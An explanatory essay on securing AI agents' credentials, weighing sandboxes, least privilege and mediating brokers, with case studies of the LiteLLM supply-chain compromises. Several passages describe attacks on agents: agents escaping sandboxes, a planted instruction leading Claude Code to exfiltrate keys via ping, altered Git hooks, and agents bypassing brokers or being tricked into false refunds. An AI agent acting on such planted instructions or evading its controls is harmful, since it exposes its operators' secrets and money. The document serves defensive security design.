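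A sandbox's settings matter as much as its technology. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project folder by default, but they can read the whole computer except for certain blocked folders. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it.

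Changes made inside a sandbox can also take effect outside it later. Docker Sandboxes can share the developer's project folder with the agent. The agent can then alter a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when the developer saves a version of the code. The hook runs on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox, and the usual command for listing changes doesn't show the alteration. Docker's *Isolation layers* advises developers to review files from a sandbox as they would review code from someone they don't trust.

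Sandboxes sometimes fail outright. Developers have reported that their own agents left the intended environments during tests in 2026. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses one such incident, which OpenAI reported.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error (as quoted in Shostack + Friends, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005).

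Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains how to apply least privilege to a payments key. Anyone with an ordinary Stripe secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. The owner of a restricted key sets its access to each kind of resource to none, read or write, and the default is none. Stripe recommends restricted keys over unrestricted ones, especially for AI agents. The owner can check the log of a program's past requests to find out which permissions it needs. Owners can also give the key an expiry date and limit the network addresses from which it works.

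The log is a good guide for software that does the same job every day, but many agents don't. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a language model can carry out many kinds of task, and that no developer decides in advance what each one will need. The task is set by the request of a user who may know little about security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the right permissions can change during a task, and that nobody has a reliable way to turn a request in ordinary language into formal rules. Hartman describes an agent that needs to write to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next.

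This is less of a problem for the shop, because its agent has three tools and one job.

### Six failures compared

The table compares the effect of each measure, used alone, on six failures.

| Failure | Sandbox | Least privilege | Mediating layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a key | Prevents it only if the key is outside the sandbox | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it for keys that only the layer has |
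| Reuse of a stolen key elsewhere | No effect | Reduces the harm | No effect once a key has leaked |
| Harmful but permitted call | No effect | Leaves fewer such calls | Can limit their size and number |
| Data sent to a permitted host | No effect | Leaves less data to send | Can check what the agent sends |
| Direct route around the layer | Can block it | Makes it useless if the agent's own identity has no access | Makes it useless if only the layer has the key |
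| Malicious local package | Limits what it can reach | Limits what it can do | Protects the keys but not local files |

Least privilege limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, but a key with few permissions is as easy to copy as one with many. If the key works only from the shop's network addresses, for example, the thief can't use it from his own computer. A sandbox has no effect once the key is stolen, because the thief's computer is outside it. If the key leaks some other way, perhaps from a developer's laptop, the layer doesn't help either, because the thief can use the key without going through it.

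Sandboxing, least privilege and a layer between the model and its tools don't fully prevent the confused deputy problem, in which an agent is tricked into making a harmful call that it has permission to make. An agent that handles refunds must be able to reach the payments service from its sandbox, and it needs permission to issue refunds even under least privilege. The layer can check the order and the amount, but a false refund of $60 can still satisfy its rules.

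Data can leave a sandbox through permitted hosts because the network filter often checks only the hostname. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` gives code a way to send data out. An attacker could include a token for his own GitHub account in a planted instruction, so that the agent uploads the shop's files to that account. The proxy in Docker Sandboxes makes this harder because it overwrites the credential header on requests to services it manages. Least privilege limits the data an agent can leak, since an agent that can read only the current customer's order can't send out the whole customer list.

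Some traffic escapes filters because nobody thought of it as a way to send data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a planted instruction led Claude Code to read keys from a `.env` file and send them out with `ping`, a command for testing connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many other network commands, but not `ping`. The keys travelled in the hostname that `ping` had to look up. Docker's sandbox applies its network rules to these lookups and blocks the protocol that `ping` uses.

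The same paper classifies eleven published attacks on agents. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it shouldn't have, and at least six also involved excessive permissions. The researchers chose the attacks, so the proportions may not hold more widely. But the attacks suggest that systems need to control where data goes after it is accessed, as well as access itself.

The malicious package could be the add-on that turns order records into receipts. Code like this is an old problem. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* uses "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data without letting it release that data. A sandbox can keep the add-on away from other files and from the internet. Running it under its own user account, with access only to the records it prints, applies least privilege. A mediating layer alone keeps the payments key away from the add-on, but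 the add-on can still delete the shop's files and, if it can read the agent's session token, request refunds through the layer.

### How the measures depend on each other

Like any reference monitor, a mediating layer works only if the agent can't bypass it.

Withholding the key doesn't fully solve this problem. Hartman describes a compromised agent that finds a credential belonging to another program on the same machine and uses it to call the service directly. His CB4A draft has three rules against bypassing the broker, which he takes from cloud access security brokers, products that check traffic between a company's staff and the cloud services they use.

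1. The agent must have no direct access to stored credentials. It gets no network connection to the vault, no permission to read secrets and no access to the files that contain them. Only the part of the broker that delivers credentials can open the vault.
2. The network should enforce the use of the broker, because a compromised agent won't cooperate. A firewall can block direct connections from the agent to the services. A helper program can intercept outgoing requests and check their tokens. The system that translates hostnames into network addresses can also return the broker's address instead of the service's.
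3. The company should watch for requests that bypass the broker anyway. It can compare the service's own logs with the broker's records and plant decoy credentials that trigger an alarm when anyone uses them.

Only the first rule is mandatory in Hartman's draft. Changing the hostname lookup is the weakest method in the second rule, because code that already knows the service's IP address can skip the lookup. The firewall doesn't fit Hartman's preferred design, in which agents with short-lived tokens call the services directly, so the company would need the helper program there. Hartman also concedes that network enforcement may not be feasible on shared development machines without container isolation.

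A sandbox in turn depends on somebody keeping the keys out of it. In one mode, Docker Sandboxes give the agent a read-only view of the developer's project and a private copy to work on. The agent can't damage the original, but it can read every file in it, including a `.env` file that Git ignores. Blocking internet access wouldn't fully protect a key in that file, because the shop's agent still has to send its context to the model provider and its replies to customers.

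The credentials that the layer adds should also follow least privilege. If the shop gives its layer an administrator's token, every request that passes the checks runs with administrator permissions. *CapSeal* (2026) notes that older systems already let programs use secrets without revealing them, but assume that the program's own logic is trustworthy, whereas an attacker can steer an agent. If a developer mistakenly writes a rule that allows any request to the payments service, a tricked agent with access to an unrestricted key through the layer could change the shop's bank account. The payments service would refuse that request if the key only allowed refunds. A narrower key also limits the damage if someone breaks into the layer.

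GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically on a software repository, combine the three measures. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in a container, and a firewall controls its internet traffic. Separate containers hold the credentials for the model provider and the MCP servers. While the agent runs, it can only read from GitHub, and its proposed changes go into a buffer. After it finishes, ordinary software removes forbidden types of change, secrets and unwanted links, and enforces limits, such as three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run. GitHub added these checks because an agent without secrets can still flood a repository with pointless issues. The post explains the design but doesn't measure how many attacks it stops.

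### How much the shop could lose

Suppose the shop keeps the $100 limit from its refund policy and adds a rule that the layer may send at most 20 refunds a day. As long as the layer enforces both limits, the most that false refunds can cost is:

```
20 refunds × $100 = $2,000 a day
```

The real loss would probably be much smaller. It would reach $2,000 only if every refund that day were false and for the full $100, and the policy also requires each order to belong to the customer who wrote the ticket. If nobody notices the fraud over a three-day weekend, the maximum rises to $6,000.

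The calculation works only if the layer counts refunds across all sessions. GitHub's limit of three pull requests applies to each run, so ten runs could produce 30. If the shop's limit applied to each ticket, an attacker could open more tickets. The count also shouldn't reset at midnight, because an attacker could then get 20 refunds just before midnight and 20 just after, for a total of $4,000 within minutes. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

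A low limit also makes honest customers wait once an attacker has used up the 20 refunds. A shop with 200 genuine refunds a day would need a limit at least that high, which would raise the maximum loss to at least $20,000 a day.

If an unrestricted key leaks, none of the shop's limits apply. How much the thief takes depends on the money in the account, the payments service's own checks and how soon the shop revokes the key.

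A refunds-only key would prevent payouts and new charges, but the permissions Stripe describes don't cap the amount or number of refunds. A thief who refunded 500 past orders of $200 each would cost the shop $100,000. The shop therefore still needs the layer's limits and has to keep the key secret.

### Caging the Agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a combined design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leak of patient data could break US privacy law. The agents use Claude models and run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives them shell access.

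In the design, each agent runs in a container under gVisor. A second container next to it holds the keys, injects them into requests and limits the requests' rate, size and destination. Network rules allow each agent to reach only a few hosts. A research agent, for example, can reach Anthropic, GitHub and Linear, a project management service. The design also labels untrusted text in the prompt and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Maiti considers this the weakest part, because it works only if the model obeys.

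The isolation adds little overhead, by Maiti's figures. gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. gVisor also slows sequential file reading by about 20% to 40%.

An audit of the nine machines on 11 March 2026 found four serious problems on three of them. One agent's start-up file contained 12 credentials, and another's contained a key for Amazon's AI service. On two machines, any user could read the configuration file where OpenClaw stores its credentials. The company fixed all four problems the same day. However, it saved backups of the start-up files, which may still contain the keys, and Maiti doesn't report that anyone replaced the exposed keys. Four less serious findings, all about `.env` files in the agents' workspaces, remained open. The other six machines had no problems above low severity.

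The audit found serious exposures on a third of the agents' machines, which supports the case for moving keys off them, but it didn't test the combined design. The paper's summary describes that design as deployed, yet a later section lists gVisor, the key container and the network rules for each agent as the target of a migration. The most recent version in use still stored credentials in `.env` files. By then the company had mostly improved ordinary security, such as firewalls, file permissions and logging. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, although the dated events cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March.

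Maiti assesses the design's protection by comparing it with eleven case studies from an earlier experiment in which researchers attacked OpenClaw agents. He concludes that it directly addresses nine, but one of these is a case of agents helping each other, which needed no defence. He matched the attacks to defences on paper and doesn't report running any of the attacks against the finished design.

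The design's network rules seem to apply to the agent and its key container as one unit, so the agent could connect to GitHub directly. It would not have the company's key, but it could still upload data with an attacker's token.

The agent that runs the audits is a larger risk. It can log in to all nine machines, and Maiti acknowledges that this makes it the most valuable target in the fleet. The planned network rules would also let it reach the internal address where Google's cloud gives credentials to programs, so it might obtain a credential without going through the key container. The company limits the agent's permissions and keeps a log that the agent can't alter. Maiti suggests separating the scanning from the repairs or using ordinary scanning software instead of an agent. Ordinary software seems the better choice, since searching files for keys and checking who can read them don't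 require a language model.

### When a simpler design is enough

Anthropic's deployment guide says that not every deployment needs maximum security. For many solo developers, it recommends a lightweight sandbox that is easy to set up. An agent that only reformats code in a copy of a folder and uses no outside service has no service credentials to protect, so a sandbox is enough.

A read-only, short-lived token in an isolated environment can also be enough. Suppose the shop wants a weekly report on how many parcels each courier has lost. The agent needs one database table, which lists couriers and deliveries but contains no customer data. The shop can give the agent a read-only token for this table that expires after 15 minutes, and run the agent in a container that can connect only to the database and the model provider. If the token leaks, a thief gets a few minutes' access to delivery statistics,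 or none if the database accepts connections only from the container's network. A mediating layer would add little protection and be one more component to maintain.

This reasoning depends on the data being harmless if exposed. Exposing patient records is itself harmful, and a thief could copy many of them in 15 minutes. An agent that works with such records needs a layer that masks the results, even if the agent has read-only access.

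The support agent issues refunds, so a read-only token won't work. It has only three fixed tools and no shell, so a small tool gateway that applies the refund policy and counts the day's refunds is enough. If the shop later gives the agent a shell or installs add-ons from strangers, the agent will also need a sandbox.

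## Risks of the mediating layer itself

Moving the payments key into a mediating layer takes it off a machine that reads strangers' messages. One objection is that this only moves the risk. The shop has one key, but a large company's layer might hold hundreds, and someone who broke into it could take them all. The security company Trend Micro makes this point about AI proxies that gather API keys and cloud credentials. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, a researcher at Endor Labs argues that attackers deliberately choose tools that run close to many credentials.

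Services that store other people's keys have had break-ins. In May 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, its platform for running applications. The company suspected that the intruder had accessed some of the secrets users had stored there. It revoked some tokens and advised users to replace their keys.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface. A company that runs it usually gives it a key for each provider. It sits mainly between programs and models, unlike the shop's layer, but like that layer, it holds many credentials in one place.

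The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a poisoned version, and LiteLLM's build system ran it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three causes of the compromise: the build system did not require a known version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could therefore read them.

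On 24 March the attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both had malicious code in the gateway's main program, and the second also had a file that Python runs whenever it starts. The second version could therefore steal credentials from a machine where LiteLLM was installed but never used. The code collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. It sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

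The attack could reach anyone who installed LiteLLM during that time without specifying an older version, including people who had never chosen to use it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor brought the package onto an engineer's machine as a dependency. The company noticed because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed.

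The March attack is weaker support for the objection than it first appears. LiteLLM reports that the attack did not affect companies using the gateway's official Docker image, because the image didn't use the altered packages. The attackers used a popular package to search every machine that installed it, and many of the keys they found were scattered copies in environment variables and configuration files. A company that ran its gateway from an altered package was worse off, because the malware could read any provider keys in the gateway's environment.

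### The figures in the CB4A draft

Hartman uses the attack to argue for his broker. He writes that the campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities, but he cites no source for either figure, and LiteLLM's notice contains neither.

Reports of the LiteLLM attack used the figure 500,000 for different things. TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* gives it as the possible number of people who downloaded the package. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) gives it as the number of stolen credentials, and Fixed Intel, summarising a BleepingComputer article, gives it as the number of times the malware sent data out. These can't all be the same quantity, because one machine can send data many times and one transfer can contain many credentials.

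Better evidence appeared in August. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153 GB archive of stolen data that the security company Hudson Rock obtained. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of the archive's 433,909 files to 2,488 corporate domains. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont says in Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) that he confirmed the data is genuine. Another company, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset. The Hacker News (2026) warns that this figure is not a count of victims, because a captured file doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in it. At least one company, Mercor, has said that the altered LiteLLM versions affected it.

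Most of this exposure began before the altered LiteLLM packages went online on 24 March, so they did not cause it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) first appeared before that date. Collection began 18 minutes after the poisoned Trivy came out, so Trivy is the likely source. The records also contain far more than keys for AI models, with 321 organisations exposing Amazon cloud keys and 157 exposing OpenAI keys.

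Hartman's 300 GB might include unpublished data, but the known archive is about half that size. The best-supported estimate is that roughly 2,500 organisations were possibly exposed, mostly through a security scanner. The attack illustrates why long-lived keys shouldn't be kept in environment variables, but it is poor evidence of how often attackers empty a gateway's store.

### A second compromise in October

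A later attack on LiteLLM supports the objection more directly, because it began with a credential stored centrally for agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes an internal platform that ran agents and let them propose code changes on GitHub. On 27 May the company accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository. It soon removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

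On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and take the agents' GitHub token. It belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. He used it to steal two engineers' tokens, and on 21 October he published a malicious version of LiteLLM. The agents needed only a token that could propose changes, which would have been much less useful to him.

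This time the malware also reached the Docker images. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026), it tried to read credentials stored in the databases of LiteLLM gateways. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) calls the keys in such gateways the most valuable in a company's AI systems. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads and attempts to use stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

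In both attacks, someone had failed to fully revoke an exposed credential. SOCRadar traces the March campaign to a token stolen in February from Trivy's developers, who replaced it in a way that left the attackers some access. A company that keeps its keys in one layer can replace them more easily, but it still has to replace them, including the layer's own administrator key.

### Dividing the broker

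Hartman addresses concentration mainly by splitting the broker in two. One component decides whether to allow a request and has no access to credentials. The other delivers credentials only when it receives an approval signed by the first. In the shop, the first would apply the refund policy and the second would add the payments key.

An attacker who takes over the deciding component can't read the payments key, but he could sign approvals for false refunds, and the delivery component would carry them out. If he takes over the delivery component, he doesn't need an approval, because he can read the keys it handles. The split is still worthwhile because the deciding component has to process requests that an attacker may have influenced, and a flaw in that code would not expose the keys directly. It offers less protection when both components run on one machine, as Hartman allows for small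 installations, because an attacker who controls the machine controls both.

When the broker mints tokens, the delivery component fetches each long-lived credential it needs from a separate vault and erases it straight after use. Hartman admits that the credential must exist briefly in the component's memory and calls this risk "irreducible" for minting. Malware can read secrets from memory, and SOCRadar reports that the March malware did so with running build jobs. An attacker inside the delivery component might not have to wait for a request, since the component can open the vault. The vault therefore needs its own limits on which credentials the component may fetch and how often.

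Federated identity removes the stored credential. *Decouple Agent Auth From Your MCP Server* (Twist, 2026) explains how this works in a gateway from Twist's company, Zuplo. The gateway presents a signed statement of its identity to Google's cloud, which the customer has configured to trust Zuplo's signature. Google returns a short-lived token for one service. A thief who copied the gateway's stored files would find no keys for Google's cloud, which supports Twist's conclusion that the gateway has no keys to leak. But an attacker who controls the running gateway can still request tokens, and someone who stole Zuplo's signing key might be able to impersonate the gateway. The shop couldn't use this method for refunds because its payments service accepts only the secret key.

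LiteLLM's history shows this limit. After March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to replace the stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones issued to the build system. In October the attacker controlled the build system and made it publish the malicious version, so he didn't have to steal a publishing credential.

Hartman also requires a log that neither component can alter or delete. The October attack supports this requirement. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete records of the release, which left investigators with fewer logs. Even a tamper-proof log helps only after the theft, and it won't include refunds that a thief makes from his own computer with a copied key.

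### Outages and exceptions

A mediating layer needs a way to handle failures in its own parts. Hartman's broker stops issuing credentials if the deciding component, the delivery component, the vault or the log is down. If only the service for human approvals fails, the broker keeps processing low-risk requests and refuses the others.

This is the safe choice, but it makes outages more common. Suppose each of the four essential parts works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently. The share of time when all four work is:

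```
0.999^4 ≈ 0.996
```

The broker would then be unavailable for about 35 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single part. Every agent that depends on it would stop at once, whereas an agent with its own key could keep working. The shop's customers would wait longer for refunds, which is tolerable. A hospital whose agents schedule urgent treatment would need spare copies of each part, and every copy that handles credentials is another target for attackers.

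Outages also create pressure to bypass the layer. A developer facing angry customers may temporarily put the payments key back on the agent's machine and forget to remove it. Hartman lists such undocumented bypasses as a serious threat and proposes an official emergency procedure. Two people must authorise it, and it expires after 30 minutes by default. It skips the deciding component but still writes to the log, and a review must follow. The procedure doesn't work if the vault, the delivery component or the log has failed. Hartman also leaves it out of the minimum version of CB4A, even though that version refuses requests during failures, so a company using it would have to improvise.

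LiteLLM made an exception of this kind shortly before the October attack. Normally, an account tied to a physical device in its office had to approve each release. That week the company wanted to publish fixes more often, so it let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang points out that an owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule himself, so the attack would probably have succeeded without the exception, but the exception made him less likely to be noticed.

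### Unsafe defaults

Configuration errors can undo a layer's protection even without an attack, by giving an agent more access than anyone intended. The error in the Corvic connector only stopped it from working.

Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes a risky default in a free gateway from the company Tuskira. Each agent sends a gateway key and the name of a profile, which lists the tools the agent may use. Unless the administrator has tied the key to a profile, the caller can name any profile. If the shop also had an accounting agent with permission to change bank details, a thief with the support agent's unbound key could get that permission by naming the accounting profile. Tying each key to one profile prevents this.

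Tuskira's demonstration set-up also stores the prompts sent to models and their responses, up to 1 MiB each, so that administrators can view them. These may contain customer messages, private code and any credential that reached the context. While investigating the October attack, LiteLLM reported that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, so a gateway that logged responses could store the token. LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had found his tokens this way, but later traced the first one to the agent platform. One setting in Tuskira's gateway turns storage off, and anyone who keeps using the demonstration set-up should check it before connecting real agents.

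### Added delay

Good measurements of the total delay a credential broker adds are hard to find. Hartman gives a specification figure of less than 10 milliseconds for an automatic approval but reports no test. ToolMinimize and Santos-Grueiro's check usually add a millisecond or two, but that doesn't include the time needed to fetch a key or send the request through another machine.

The shop's customers wouldn't notice even a fairly slow layer that added 50 milliseconds to a refund, because the model takes far longer than that to respond. For an agent that read a million files one after another, the same delay would add almost 14 hours, so minting would suit it better. Human approval takes far longer than any software check. Hartman's default is to refuse a request if nobody answers within five minutes, so a legitimate refund could fail because the supervisor is at lunch.

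### One guarded store or many copies

Whether concentration is worse depends on how many copies it replaces and how well the company protects the store. Suppose a company has 50 keys, each on four machines, and each machine has a 2% chance of leaking its keys in a given year. If the four leaks are independent, the chance that a particular key leaks is:

```
1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%
```

The company would lose about 3.9 keys a year on average. Moving all 50 into one store that also has a 2% chance of a break-in would reduce that average to one. The store would have to be almost four times as likely to be broken into as an ordinary machine before the company lost more keys on average.

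The average doesn't show that the store loses no keys in most years and all 50 in a bad one. An attacker with all the keys can do things that no single key would allow. Attackers also have more reason to target the store, so its chance of a break-in may be well above 2%. However, separate copies are less independent than they look. In March the same malware searched thousands of build jobs within days. If one attack always hit all four machines together, the scattered keys would leak no more often than keys in a store with a 2% risk, and the company would lose the advantage of moving them there.

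Scattered copies of credentials are the worse choice when agents run shell commands or strangers' add-ons on the machines that hold the copies. They are also the worse choice when nobody knows where all the copies are, because the company can't be sure it has replaced every key after a leak. Some files in Hudson Rock's archive contain passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so the affected companies may not know they need to act.

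A central store is worse when one administrator key opens everything, when it holds unrestricted long-lived keys, or when it installs new software automatically and shares a machine with other programs. It is also worse if the company leaves the old copies in place, because an attacker can then target either. A large company can limit the damage by running separate layers for different departments, each with its own administrators and only the keys it needs, though it then has more systems to update.

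The layer is the better place for the shop's payments key. The layer holds only that key, so moving it there doesn't concentrate credentials in one place, and the layer can run on a machine that executes no code from the agent. The shop still has to delete the old `.env` file and replace the key it contained.
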